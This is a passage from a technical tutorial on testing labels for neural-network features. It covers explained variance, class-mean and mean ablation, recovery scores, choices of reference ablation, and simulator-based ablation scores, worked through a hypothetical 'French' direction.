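Rane and colleagues tested ICON on synthetic images where they knew the true shares. Of 100 candidate concepts, 15 affected the images. The other 85 did not, but many of them correlated with one that did. The researchers scored each method's error from 0 (a perfect match with the true shares) to 1. In the two internal layers they examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. As the correlation between the irrelevant and the real concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the credit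 assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 16 under the marginal method and by a factor of at most 1.2 under ICON.

The advantage disappeared at the network's output, which is a single number. The partial method had an error of 0.14 there, and ICON had 0.15. The activation of a neuron or direction is also a single number, so a test of one feature may need only an ordinary regression that includes the competing labels.

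The skin-cancer experiment shows that a correlation in the test data can make a concept seem more important to a network than it is. Rane and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs without a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to use one. They then pasted a lens into test images, mostly of melanoma, until the correlation between lens and melanoma reached 0.94. A linear probe, which measures how well the concept can be predicted from the layer, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance in the last two layers. ICON assigned it less than 1%. When they trained classifiers on images with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma cases, the share ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose to 43%.

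Two other tests of ICON used models that read brain scans. The first model appeared to detect binge drinking with 60% accuracy, but ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. After retraining on data where sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The second model estimated a person's age. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to true age and left 22% unexplained. A linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, but ICON attributed none of the variance to it. A separate statistical test also found no significant dependence of the model's output on employment status once age and the other concepts were fixed.

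ICON's rule suits a search for shortcuts, where false alarms are the main worry, but it can hide a weaker concept that the network does encode. The simulation hardly tested this because the variables that shaped its images were independent. Rane and colleagues also note that the unexplained share combines concepts missing from the list with concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly. They add that the method only observes activations, so its findings need separate checks. For the French direction, the most useful check is to collect text in which only one of the two concepts is present, such as English articles about Lyon and French articles about Quebec.

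### Other quantities called explained variance

ICON's shares refer to a whole layer, while the 0.64 refers to one direction. If the variances of a layer's neurons add up to 800, the French direction, with a variance of 4.00, carries 0.5% of that total, and the part the label explains is 0.32% of it. You can't tell from either percentage whether "French" is a good name for the direction, because a label can explain nearly all or very little of a direction's variance, whatever share of the layer's variance the direction carries.

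In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) define variance explained without reference to a label, as the share of a layer's variance that lies along a given neuron or direction. They compared neurons with *principal components*, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. In most layers of the image model AlexNet, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

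In papers on SAEs, "variance explained" usually refers to how closely the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ matches the layer's activation vector $x$. An SAE can score 0.95 on this measure and still lose the French direction entirely, because that direction accounts for only 0.5% of the layer's variance. A high score also doesn't show that the latents are labeled correctly, because the calculation doesn't use the labels.

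Even for reconstruction, researchers use several formulas. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, compared two that were in common use, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

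The first formula divides the total error by the total variance, and matches the $R^2$ of a regression. The second, which the software packages SAELens and SAEBench used, computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios, which gives extra weight to tokens close to the mean. For the French direction in version B, with the class mean as the prediction, the first formula gives 0.64 and the second gives −2.79. Legal tokens that are not French have an activation of 2.2, which is 0.4 from the overall mean but 1.2 from their class mean, so each has a ratio of $(1.2/0.4)^2 = 9$. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, few tokens are that close to the mean, and the two formulas give much closer results.

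The difference between the two formulas was large enough to affect a published comparison. Heimersheim clustered a small model's activations and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. He reported that this explained up to 90% of the variance and only SAEs with more than 100 active latents per token could match it. However, he had used the first formula for the clusters and taken SAE scores computed with the second. After he used one formula for both and corrected a smaller mistake, the clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, and the better SAEs explained clearly more, often over 90%.

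The smaller mistake was that Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean when computing the total variance. This barely affected those results, but for the French direction it would raise the score from 0.64 to 0.80 without improving the prediction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) uses a third formula to score predictions of whole vectors. It computes $R^2$ separately for each dimension and averages the results, which gives every dimension equal weight regardless of its variance.

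### What to compare the result with

**Shuffled labels.** Randomly reassigning the labels shows what the score would be if the label and the activation were unrelated. With $K$ classes and $n$ tokens, the expected score is $(K-1)/(n-1)$, or 0.0001 for the French example. With 10,000 tokens, even an explained variance of 0.002 would be far above chance, so evidence that an effect exists does not show that it is large. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports the two separately, with a share of variance as a descriptive measure and a shuffling test for significance. If each document is in one language, the tester should shuffle labels between whole documents, because shuffling single tokens would break up the real data's runs of same-language tokens.

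French and non-French text differ in many ways, so the label will explain some variance along almost any direction. On average, it explains about the same share of variance along a random direction as it does across the whole layer. A direction named "French" should score well above that. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a fairer comparison uses random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations. If someone chose the French direction as the best of 10,000 candidates, the right comparison is the best of 10,000 random directions. These baselines are easy to get wrong. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel (2024) found that earlier experiments, which pushed activations along baseline directions to measure the effect on the output, were flawed because they subtracted the original activation when constructing supposedly neutral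 directions. Daniel replaced these with directions that did not use the original activation.

Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of a score depends on what the network learned. SAE scores can depend on it very little. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar reconstruction and explanation scores for trained and untrained networks in many settings. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained about the same fraction of variance in the small model Pythia-70m before and after training. A French direction could also appear in an untrained network, because every token starts with its own random vector, which already makes common French words distinguishable from English ones.

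**Token identity.** A direction that responds to "le", "et" and "dans" wherever they occur would score well on the label "French" even if it didn't track the language of the passage. To test for this, the tester predicts each activation from the token alone, using the average activation for that token. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes this baseline as a simple lookup table. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI study in which GPT-4 explained neurons in GPT-2 XL, to find neurons that respond to more than the current token, including some that respond to similes. Token identity matters well beyond the first layers. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), adding a lookup table with one vector per token improved SAE reconstructions in layers 5 to 11 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small.

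If token identity explains as much variance as the French label, the tester should compare the direction's activation in French and English passages on tokens that occur in both languages, such as "restaurant" or "table". The activation should be higher in the French passages only if the direction encodes French text rather than French words.

A lookup table has thousands of classes, which makes its score too high. With 3,000 different tokens in a sample of 10,000, shuffled labels would explain 0.30 of the variance, because an average of a few noisy activations partly fits their noise. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) avoids a similar problem by estimating each quantity twice, once from each half of the data, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average. In a simulation, raising the noise to fifty times the variance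 between words and classes barely changed the result. For a lookup table, this means computing the difference between each token's average activation and the overall average in both halves, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products. It is simpler to compute the averages on one half and measure the prediction error on the other, but this tends to give a slightly low score.

A *bootstrap* draws many new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the score on each. The middle 95% of these scores form a bootstrap interval. The tester should draw whole documents, because activations within a document resemble each other. Cagnetta and Acevedo found in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) that this resemblance extends over longer stretches of text in deeper layers.

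Correlation between tokens from the same document can widen the interval considerably. Suppose the 10,000 tokens in version A come from 50 documents of 200 tokens, each in one language, and the residuals of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.1. The tokens then estimate a class mean only about as precisely as 480 independent tokens would. If the proportion of French stays fixed, the interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.61 to 0.67, while drawing single tokens would give 0.63 to 0.65. Neither interval accounts for errors in the labels or a change of corpus.

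### What explained variance cannot show

Class means can miss a clear relationship. For example, a neuron's activation might be +3 on half of all French tokens, −3 on the other half and 0 on all other tokens. The activation identifies French perfectly, but both classes have a mean of 0, so the label explains none of the variance. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions instead. Its score, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when the activation has the same distribution in every class and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. The score gives each class equal weight, so it does not depend on how common a concept is. On a dataset of news topics, neurons in Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.37, and the latents of two SAEs averaged 0.65 and 0.71. Part of that difference may come from the rule that a feature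 active on only one class scores 1, which favours latents that rarely activate.

Explained variance also weights every token equally, but a network may depend on only a few. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their effect on later layers when their activations were in the top or bottom 3%. Removing the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Whether a label explains most of a neuron's variance or little of it, it could be right or wrong about the activations that matter most.

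The share also does not measure whether later layers use the activation, or what they use it for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Later layers might use it to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and "full stops" would explain its variance equally well in both cases. A feature with a low share can still have a large effect. Language labels explained only 5% of the variance of Tezuka and Inoue's early-layer neurons for Korean. When they set 1,000 such neurons to zero, about 0.2% of the total, the model's middle layers lost much of their ability to distinguish a translation from an unrelated sentence. Setting 1,000 random neurons from the same layers to zero had almost no effect. The recovery score, which measures damage to the output, can therefore be far from 0.64 for the French direction.

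Versions A and B both score 0.64. Adding a label for legal prose to the regression would raise the explained variance to 1.00 in version B and leave it at 0.64 in version A, but we can't tell from the original score which label to add.

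## Replacing the activation with the mean of its class

The first intervention replaces each activation with the mean of its class, so all French tokens share one activation and all other tokens share another. This removes the variance that the label doesn't explain and keeps the average difference between French and other tokens. If later layers use only whether a token is French, they should work almost as well after the replacement.

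### The edit and the recovery score

The test takes five steps:

1. Split the test data into two halves, keeping each document whole. On the first half, compute the class means and the overall mean. For the French direction, these are 5.0, 1.0 and 1.8.
2. Run the second half through the untouched network and record its predictions.
3. Run the second half again, setting each token's activation to the mean for its own label.
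4. Run it once more, setting every activation to the overall mean. This is *mean ablation*, and it removes all the information that the direction carries about individual tokens.
5. Measure how far each edited run departs from the untouched one.

As with the lookup table for token identity, computing the means on separate data matters mainly when there are many classes.

In step 3, the layer's vector $h$ becomes

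$$h' = h + (\mu_y - a)\,d$$

where $a$ is the token's activation and $\mu_y$ is the mean of its class. A French token with an activation of 6.2 moves by −1.2 along $d$, and everything perpendicular to $d$ stays the same. Mean ablation uses the overall mean $\bar a$ in place of $\mu_y$. For an SAE latent, $d$ is the latent's vector in the dictionary and $a$ is the latent's own activation. Adding the change to the original vector, instead of running the network on the SAE's output, avoids counting the SAE's reconstruction errors as damage.

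The edit covers all tokens of a document in one run, because attention lets one token's activation affect the predictions for later tokens. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes an exception for the first position. That position holds the same padding token in every input, and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out.

The *recovery score* compares the average damage from the two edits:

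$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

The score is 1 if the class means work as well as the real activations, 0 if they work no better than the overall mean, and negative if they do more damage than the overall mean. According to Bau Lab, OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL used the same formula for its "ablation score", with replacement values from a simulator instead of class means. The ablation score required a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly reported correlations.

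Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used class means in a similar way in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They gave GPT-2 Small incomplete sentences to finish. In one example, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a book to someone, and the model should predict "Mary". Each sentence had three labels: the name to predict, the repeated name, and the order of the two names. For each label, they averaged an attention head's output over all sentences with the same value of that label, then subtracted the head's overall mean. They rebuilt the head's output for a sentence by adding the three differences to the overall mean. The rebuilt outputs were sufficient for the model to do the task.

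Makelov and colleagues also ran the complementary test, which removes the part of the activation that the labels explain and keeps the rest. For the French direction, this would set each activation to $1.8 + (a - \mu_y)$. If the label captures what later layers use, this edit should do nearly as much damage as mean ablation.

### Two measures of damage

Let $p$ be the original distribution over the next token and $q$ the distribution after the edit. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the whole prediction changed:

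$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The *loss* is $-\log q(x)$, where $x$ is the token that comes next in the text. Suppose the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.3 and 0.2. If an edit swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss stays the same but the divergence is 0.04.

The average rise in loss would equal the divergence if the next token were drawn at random from $p$. *Right Reset* (2026) points out that corpus text is not drawn from $p$, so the two can differ.

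Li and Janson prefer divergence, partly because it needs less data, since it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens while the loss uses only the probability of the token that occurred. Divergence also can't be negative, whereas the loss can fall after an ablation if something that helps the network on other kinds of text hurts it on this kind. If mean ablation lowers the loss, a recovery score based on loss is meaningless.

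Divergence, however, increases whenever the predictions change, even if the new ones are just as accurate. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that makes it neither better nor worse on average. Removing the noise would cause divergence but wouldn't raise the loss. A tester should report both measures, because a low recovery score for divergence and a high one for loss would suggest that the leftover changes the predictions without improving them.

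OpenAI used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats $p$ and $q$ symmetrically and never exceeds $\log 2$. For small changes it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so both give about the same recovery score. For large changes, the upper limit mainly reduces the measured damage from mean ablation, which tends to lower the score.

### Why the benchmark is 0.64

To interpret a recovery score, we need to know what it would be if the leftover mattered exactly as much as its size suggests. The calculation starts from an approximation that Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive for small changes. If an edit moves the activation from $a$ to $a'$, then

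$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{g}{2}\,(a' - a)^2, \qquad g = d^\top J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J\, d$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the output logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities, respond to small changes in $h$. The number $g$ measures how sensitive the output is to movement along $d$. There is no term proportional to $a' - a$ because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when $a' = a$.

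Shafran and Geva do not connect this to explained variance, but the connection takes only one more assumption, that $g$ is the same for every token. Then

$$D_{\text{label}} = \frac{g}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_y - a)^2\big] = \frac{g}{2} \times 1.44, \qquad D_{\text{mean}} = \frac{g}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{g}{2} \times 4.00$$

and

$$R = 1 - \frac{1.44}{4.00} = 0.64 = \eta^2$$

The sensitivity cancels, so the recovery score equals the explained variance. The complementary edit, which keeps only the leftover, would cause damage of $\frac{g}{2} \times 2.56$. The damage from the two partial edits therefore adds up to the damage from mean ablation. If the measured damages don't add up this way, at least one assumption is wrong.

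A score above 0.64 suggests that later layers make little use of the leftover, while a lower score suggests that they depend on it more than its size would imply. The table shows how such scores could arise in version B, where French tokens have an activation of 6.2 in legal prose and 3.8 elsewhere, and all other tokens are at 2.2 or below. In the first two rows, later layers treat the activation as either on or off, and every mistake between the two does the same damage.

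| Response of later layers | Where class means do damage | Where mean ablation does damage | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on above 3.0 | Nowhere | All French tokens | 1.00 |
| Switch on above 5.5 | French legal tokens | French legal tokens | 0.00 |
| Respond in proportion | All tokens | All tokens | 0.64 |

If later layers switch on at an activation of 3.0, they use the direction only to detect French, but if they switch on at 5.5, they use it to detect French legal prose. In the second case, a French token at the class mean of 5.0 doesn't switch them on. The label explains 0.64 of the variance in both cases. If later layers instead respond in proportion to the activation, they can't use the French part and ignore the legal part, because the activation combines both in one number.

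### When the assumptions fail

The square law has good experimental support. Shafran and Geva pushed activations in four language models along 64 random directions, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one.

Equal sensitivity is a much less realistic assumption. In the same models, the output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions at a time, about 1% of the available dimensions, and these directions changed with the text. If the output is four times as sensitive to the French direction on French tokens as on other tokens, the recovery score rises to 0.79, even though later layers still respond in proportion to the leftover. If the output is instead four times as sensitive on the other tokens, the score falls to 0.46.

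Scoring each class separately removes this problem, because a sensitivity that is constant within a class cancels out. Each class then has its own benchmark, which is 0.88 for French tokens and 0.31 for the rest because mean ablation moves French tokens much further.

The calculation also treats tokens as independent, but later layers can combine them. Suppose they average the activation along the direction over 100 tokens from one document. In version A, averaging reduces the noise variance from 1.44 to 0.014 and leaves the difference between French and other documents intact, so the recovery score is 0.99. In version B, if each document is either all legal prose or has none, averaging does not shrink the leftover and the score stays at 0.64.

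The damage from large changes may not follow the square law. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that divergence in GPT-2 rose sharply only once more than 40% of the original activation had been replaced, though the divergence measure itself may account for part of this jump. If small changes have almost no effect, replacing activations with class means does little damage, and the score is above the benchmark. If damage grows in proportion to the size of the change, the score in version B falls to 0.25. Repeating both edits at half strength, moving each activation halfway to its replacement, tests the square law, under which the damage should fall to a quarter.

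Using the benchmark for loss also requires assuming that the network's probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, the rise in loss can include a positive or negative term proportional to the change in the activation. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for divergence than for loss.

### Choosing the reference ablation

Mean ablation is one way to remove the information in an activation, and using another changes the denominator of the recovery score. The table gives the benchmark for version A with four references. The damage from replacing the activation with its class mean is the same in every row.

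| Reference ablation | Replacement value | Average squared change | Benchmark recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.8 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Most common value | About 1.0 | 4.64 | 0.69 |
| Zero | 0 | 7.24 | 0.80 |
| Activation of a random token | Varies | 8.00 | 0.82 |

Under the benchmark's assumptions, the mean does the least damage of any constant, so using it as the reference gives the lowest score. Someone could raise the score from 0.64 to 0.80 just by using zero instead.

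In real networks, the mean can be far from the best constant. Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLP blocks (blocks of neurons) on the task of completing sentences with the right name. The average damage was 0.058 when they replaced a component's activation with zero, 0.056 with activations from random inputs and 0.041 with the mean. They also used gradient descent to search for the least damaging constant, and the average fell to 0.0035. For the median component, this constant did 33% as much damage as the mean and 11% as much as zero.

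Li and Janson explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes information about it. A poorly chosen replacement also inserts false information, so the network responds as if it had received a different input. They call this *spoofing*. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network depends on the component. Spoofing inflates the denominator of the recovery score, which makes any explanation look better.

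If the reference is the best constant rather than the mean, a fair comparison also uses the best constant for each class. Keeping plain means for the classes would bias the score downward. If the 33% figure applied to the French direction, a score of 0.64 against the mean would become −0.09 against the best constant. Li and Janson suggest a similar test for whether a component only sorts inputs into a few groups. It trains several constants and assigns each input the one that works best. The test doesn't use labels, so a good result would not show that the groups are "French" and "not French".

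The choice of constant mattered much less in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, where Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models. Mistral 7B predicted 60% of tokens correctly before ablation, 51% with each ablated neuron set to its most common value, 50% with each set to its mean and 48% with each set to zero. Replacing the activations with ones from random text reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%. Most of these neurons had activations centred near zero, so the three constants were nearly the same. The choice matters more for a direction whose mean is far from zero, like the French one.

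*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. However, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation when they studied which groups of components matter for a task. Changing the reference activation may not change which group matters more, but it generally changes the value of a recovery score.

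The mean is a sensible default because it has a simple benchmark and, as Makelov and colleagues note, preserves what all the inputs have in common. But it can be an unnatural value. In version B, for example, no token has an activation of 1.8. Also reporting the raw damage from replacing the activation with a second reference value, such as zero, shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference.

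### Features with too little effect to score

Mean ablation often barely changes the output, even for features that follow their concept well. The recovery score is then the ratio of two tiny numbers. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found 229 neurons in the small model Pythia-70M that distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training, though many of these soon stopped detecting German. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language.

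Fixing one neuron at its mean on English text did have a large effect, raising the fully trained model's loss on German by over 10%. Early in training, the same ablation raised the loss by only 0.4%, although the neuron already detected German with an F1 score of about 0.9. The label "German" fitted the activation well at both stages, but a recovery score would have been much harder to measure at the earlier one.

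Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found SAE latents whose activations could be fixed with no visible effect on the output. They trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions. One latent activated exactly when the model needed one more expression to complete the sequence. Fixing it at zero, or at plus or minus its largest value, did not change how many expressions the model produced in any example they show. Fixing another latent, which activated only on adjectives, had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech in the output.

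A near-zero effect from mean ablation is evidence that later layers don't use the feature. The label may still describe the activation correctly, and other features may carry the same information. The tester should report the score as undefined instead of giving a ratio.

Rounding errors can also distort small effects. Suppose mean ablation causes a divergence of 0.0005 and substituting the class means causes 0.00018, so the true score is 0.64. If rounding adds 0.0002 to both, the measured score is 0.46. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a language model with compressed copies of itself, using 16-bit numbers. The standard software function was least reliable for the copies closest to the original. About 38% of the probabilities were so small that they became zero. Computing the divergence directly from the logits gave the correct value on every token,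 to within final rounding.

Ablating random directions shows how large an effect to expect from a direction with no special role. As with explained variance, the random directions should be drawn with the same covariance as the activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that random replacements spread evenly over all directions changed the output much less than replacements with matching covariance, so they would be too weak a baseline.

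### Testing one feature or many at once

When single features have too little effect, a tester can replace several together. Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of attention heads with the same role because this had a stronger effect. For several directions in one layer, with the vectors $d_i$ as the columns of a matrix $M$, the edit is

$$h' = h + M\,(M^\top M)^{-1}(\mu_y - a)$$

where $a$ and $\mu_y$ are now lists with one entry per direction. The inverse matters when the directions are not perpendicular, because moving along one of them then changes the projection onto the others. If the features are in different layers, an edit in an early layer can change the later activations, so the tester has to set those activations again when the run reaches them.

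A group's recovery score is a poor measure of how well the label fits each member. Suppose ten directions all behave like the French one in version A, with independent noise, and later layers add them up. The class differences reinforce each other and the noise partly cancels, so the group's score is 0.95, although the label explains only 0.64 of the variance in each direction. If all ten instead carry the same legal pattern, as in version B, the score stays at 0.64.

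Replacing many features can also cause general damage unrelated to the concept. Li and Subramani chose a set of components for each task using 1,000 examples, then measured how ablating it changed accuracy on 200 others. To control for general damage, they also ablated random sets with the same number and types of components, and checked whether ablating one task's set harmed other tasks. Ablating sets of attention heads and MLP blocks harmed other tasks almost as much. A task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than other tasks' sets did with one selection method, and by 5.4 points more with another. Sets of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks.

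To apply the same checks to a group of supposed French features, we would compare the damage from mean-ablating the group with the damage from mean-ablating random groups of the same size, and compare the damage on French text with the damage on German or Spanish text. If the damage is equal in all three languages, even a high recovery score is poor evidence that "French" is the right label.

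## Replacing activations with what a description predicts

Class means require a fixed set of labels, which many explanations lack. The description "French text, especially formal prose" implies a higher activation on a statute than on a chat message, but it lists no classes. To test such a description, a tester gives it and a text to a *simulator*, a person or model that predicts the feature's activation on each token. The tester then runs the network on that text with the predictions in place of the real activations.

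Class means come from the feature's own activations, so they have the right values by construction. A simulator has to predict the activations on a text from the description alone. If its predictions perform badly, the description may be wrong, or it may be right and the simulator may have applied it to the text incorrectly.

### OpenAI's ablation score

OpenAI introduced this test in 2023, using GPT-4 to simulate neurons in GPT-2 XL. Its *ablation score* is the recovery score computed with simulated activations instead of class means. The score is $1 - D_{\text{simulated}}/D_{\text{mean}}$, where the damage $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over the positions in the text.

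The simulated activations need rescaling before they replace the real ones, because a description doesn't give units. Suppose a simulator rates every French token 10 and every other token 0. These ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the activation of the French direction, the same as the label. But under the assumptions that gave the benchmark of 0.64, inserting 10 and 0 directly would score −0.81, which is worse than mean ablation. Multiplying the ratings by 0.4 and adding 1.0 turns them into the class means, 5.0 and 1.0, and raises the score to 0.64.

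Giving the predictions the same mean and spread as the activations is not enough if the simulator is often wrong. With a correlation of 0.4, such predictions would score −0.20. The best linear rescaling also shrinks them towards the mean:

$$s'(x) = \mu + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}\,\big(s(x) - \bar{s}\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is the simulator's prediction, $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation, $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real activations, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations, and $\bar{s}$ is the average prediction. The benchmark is then $\rho^2$, or 0.16 for this simulator. A simulator that guesses at random gets 0, because its predictions shrink all the way to the mean. OpenAI calculated its multiplier and added constant from the correlation, according to Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*.

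The benchmark depends only on the correlation $\rho$, so $\rho$ can be used in place of the ablation score where the assumptions roughly hold. OpenAI found it a reasonable proxy.

Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Even these scores mainly reflect the neurons' top-activating behaviour, and OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Oikarinen and Weng note that when OpenAI measured ablation scores on randomly chosen text alone, most explanations scored very close to zero. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger networks. The simulators may be partly responsible for the low scores, because even the largest did not match people at the task.

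EleutherAI points out that correlation-based simulation scoring favours recall, but ablation scoring on ordinary text penalises overly broad descriptions more heavily. This is because every high activation the simulator wrongly predicts is inserted into the network and affects later layers.

OpenAI also tried adjusting the unit being explained to fit its explanation. Starting from a random direction, it generated an explanation and simulated the activations. It then held the simulated values fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, and repeated the cycle. Bau Lab reports that the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average correlation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search fitted these directions to their explanations, the score shows that easily described directions exist, but not whether later layers use them. For the neurons,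 a high score didn't reliably mean that the described concept affected the output through the neuron. Huang and colleagues tested for this effect and found little to none, even for the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about.

### Linear explanations of vision neurons

OpenAI's explanations came from the passages that activated each neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its highly activating inputs, using the image classifier ResNet-50. They treated each *channel*, a filter applied at every position of an image, as a neuron and averaged its output over positions to get one activation per image. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the absolute changes.

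| Most strongly activating images | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

A description that fits the top 100 images perfectly could thus miss more than 98% of the effect. The missing part can involve a different concept. For example, one channel in the last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but its lower activations were on dogs and similar animals.

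Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a *linear explanation*. The predicted activation is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$ and $w_i$ is its weight. For version B of the French direction, such an explanation would be exact once the tester adds a constant. The activation is −0.2, plus 4.0 if the token is French, plus 2.4 if it comes from legal prose.

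To find the weights, they start with a table of concept probabilities for every image, taken either from the dataset's labels or from the image model SigLIP. They pick out promising concepts with a regression that favours few non-zero weights. They then add these concepts one at a time, stopping when another concept improves the fit too little or after ten. They use 70% of the images for this search and another 20% only for the final test.

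The simulator was a larger version of SigLIP. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the simulator should not be the model that wrote the explanation. If one model did both jobs and used "leporid", a label that covers rabbits, in the same wrong sense each time, a description that would mislead a person could get a high score.

The table compares linear explanations with three earlier methods, which concentrate on the highest activations, for channels in the last block of ResNet-50.

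| Method | Average correlation | Average ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The best method more than tripled the best earlier ablation score but recovered only 7% of the damage. Squaring its correlation would give a benchmark of 14%, so at first sight the network seems to depend heavily on what the explanations leave out.

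Most of the gap comes from how they measured damage. Oikarinen and Weng replaced OpenAI's divergence with the absolute change in loss on each image. For a small edit, divergence grows with the square of the edit, but the loss on one image rises or falls roughly in proportion to it. Rises and falls would largely cancel in an ordinary average, but they cannot cancel once each is an absolute value. If the prediction errors and the activations have distributions of the same shape, the benchmark becomes

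$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

For the two kinds of linear explanation, this gives 0.044 and 0.074, almost exactly the measured scores. The agreement is partly luck, since both sides of the comparison are averages over channels with very different correlations. The three earlier methods score above the formula, which would happen if a few channels had good explanations and most had bad ones. Oikarinen and Weng saw a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores, and the formula is close to $\rho^2/2$ for small correlations. The low ablation scores therefore add little evidence against the explanations beyond the low correlations. Under the same measure, the benchmark for replacing the French direction with its class means would be about 0.39 in version A instead of 0.64.

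The rescaling also affects the score here. Oikarinen and Weng chose the multiplier and constant by gradient descent, to maximise the ablation score on a separate 10% of the images. This gave noticeably higher scores than OpenAI's method of calculating the two values from the correlation, but took more computation.

### Replacing a whole SAE encoder

Both of these studies replaced only one neuron's activations at a time. EleutherAI wanted to know whether descriptions could replace a whole layer of features at once. An SAE's *encoder* computes how active each latent is, and its *decoder* turns those activations back into a vector for the layer. If the descriptions were good enough, a language model could replace the encoder by reading the text and estimating each latent's activation from its description. Doing this in every layer would, in the limit, rewrite the network in terms that people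 can read.

The SAE, at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, has about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 are active on any one token. In EleutherAI's first experiments, replacing the entire encoder with simulated activations almost completely destroyed the model's performance. EleutherAI then split the task into three parts: finding the active latents, ruling out the inactive ones, and predicting how active each one is.

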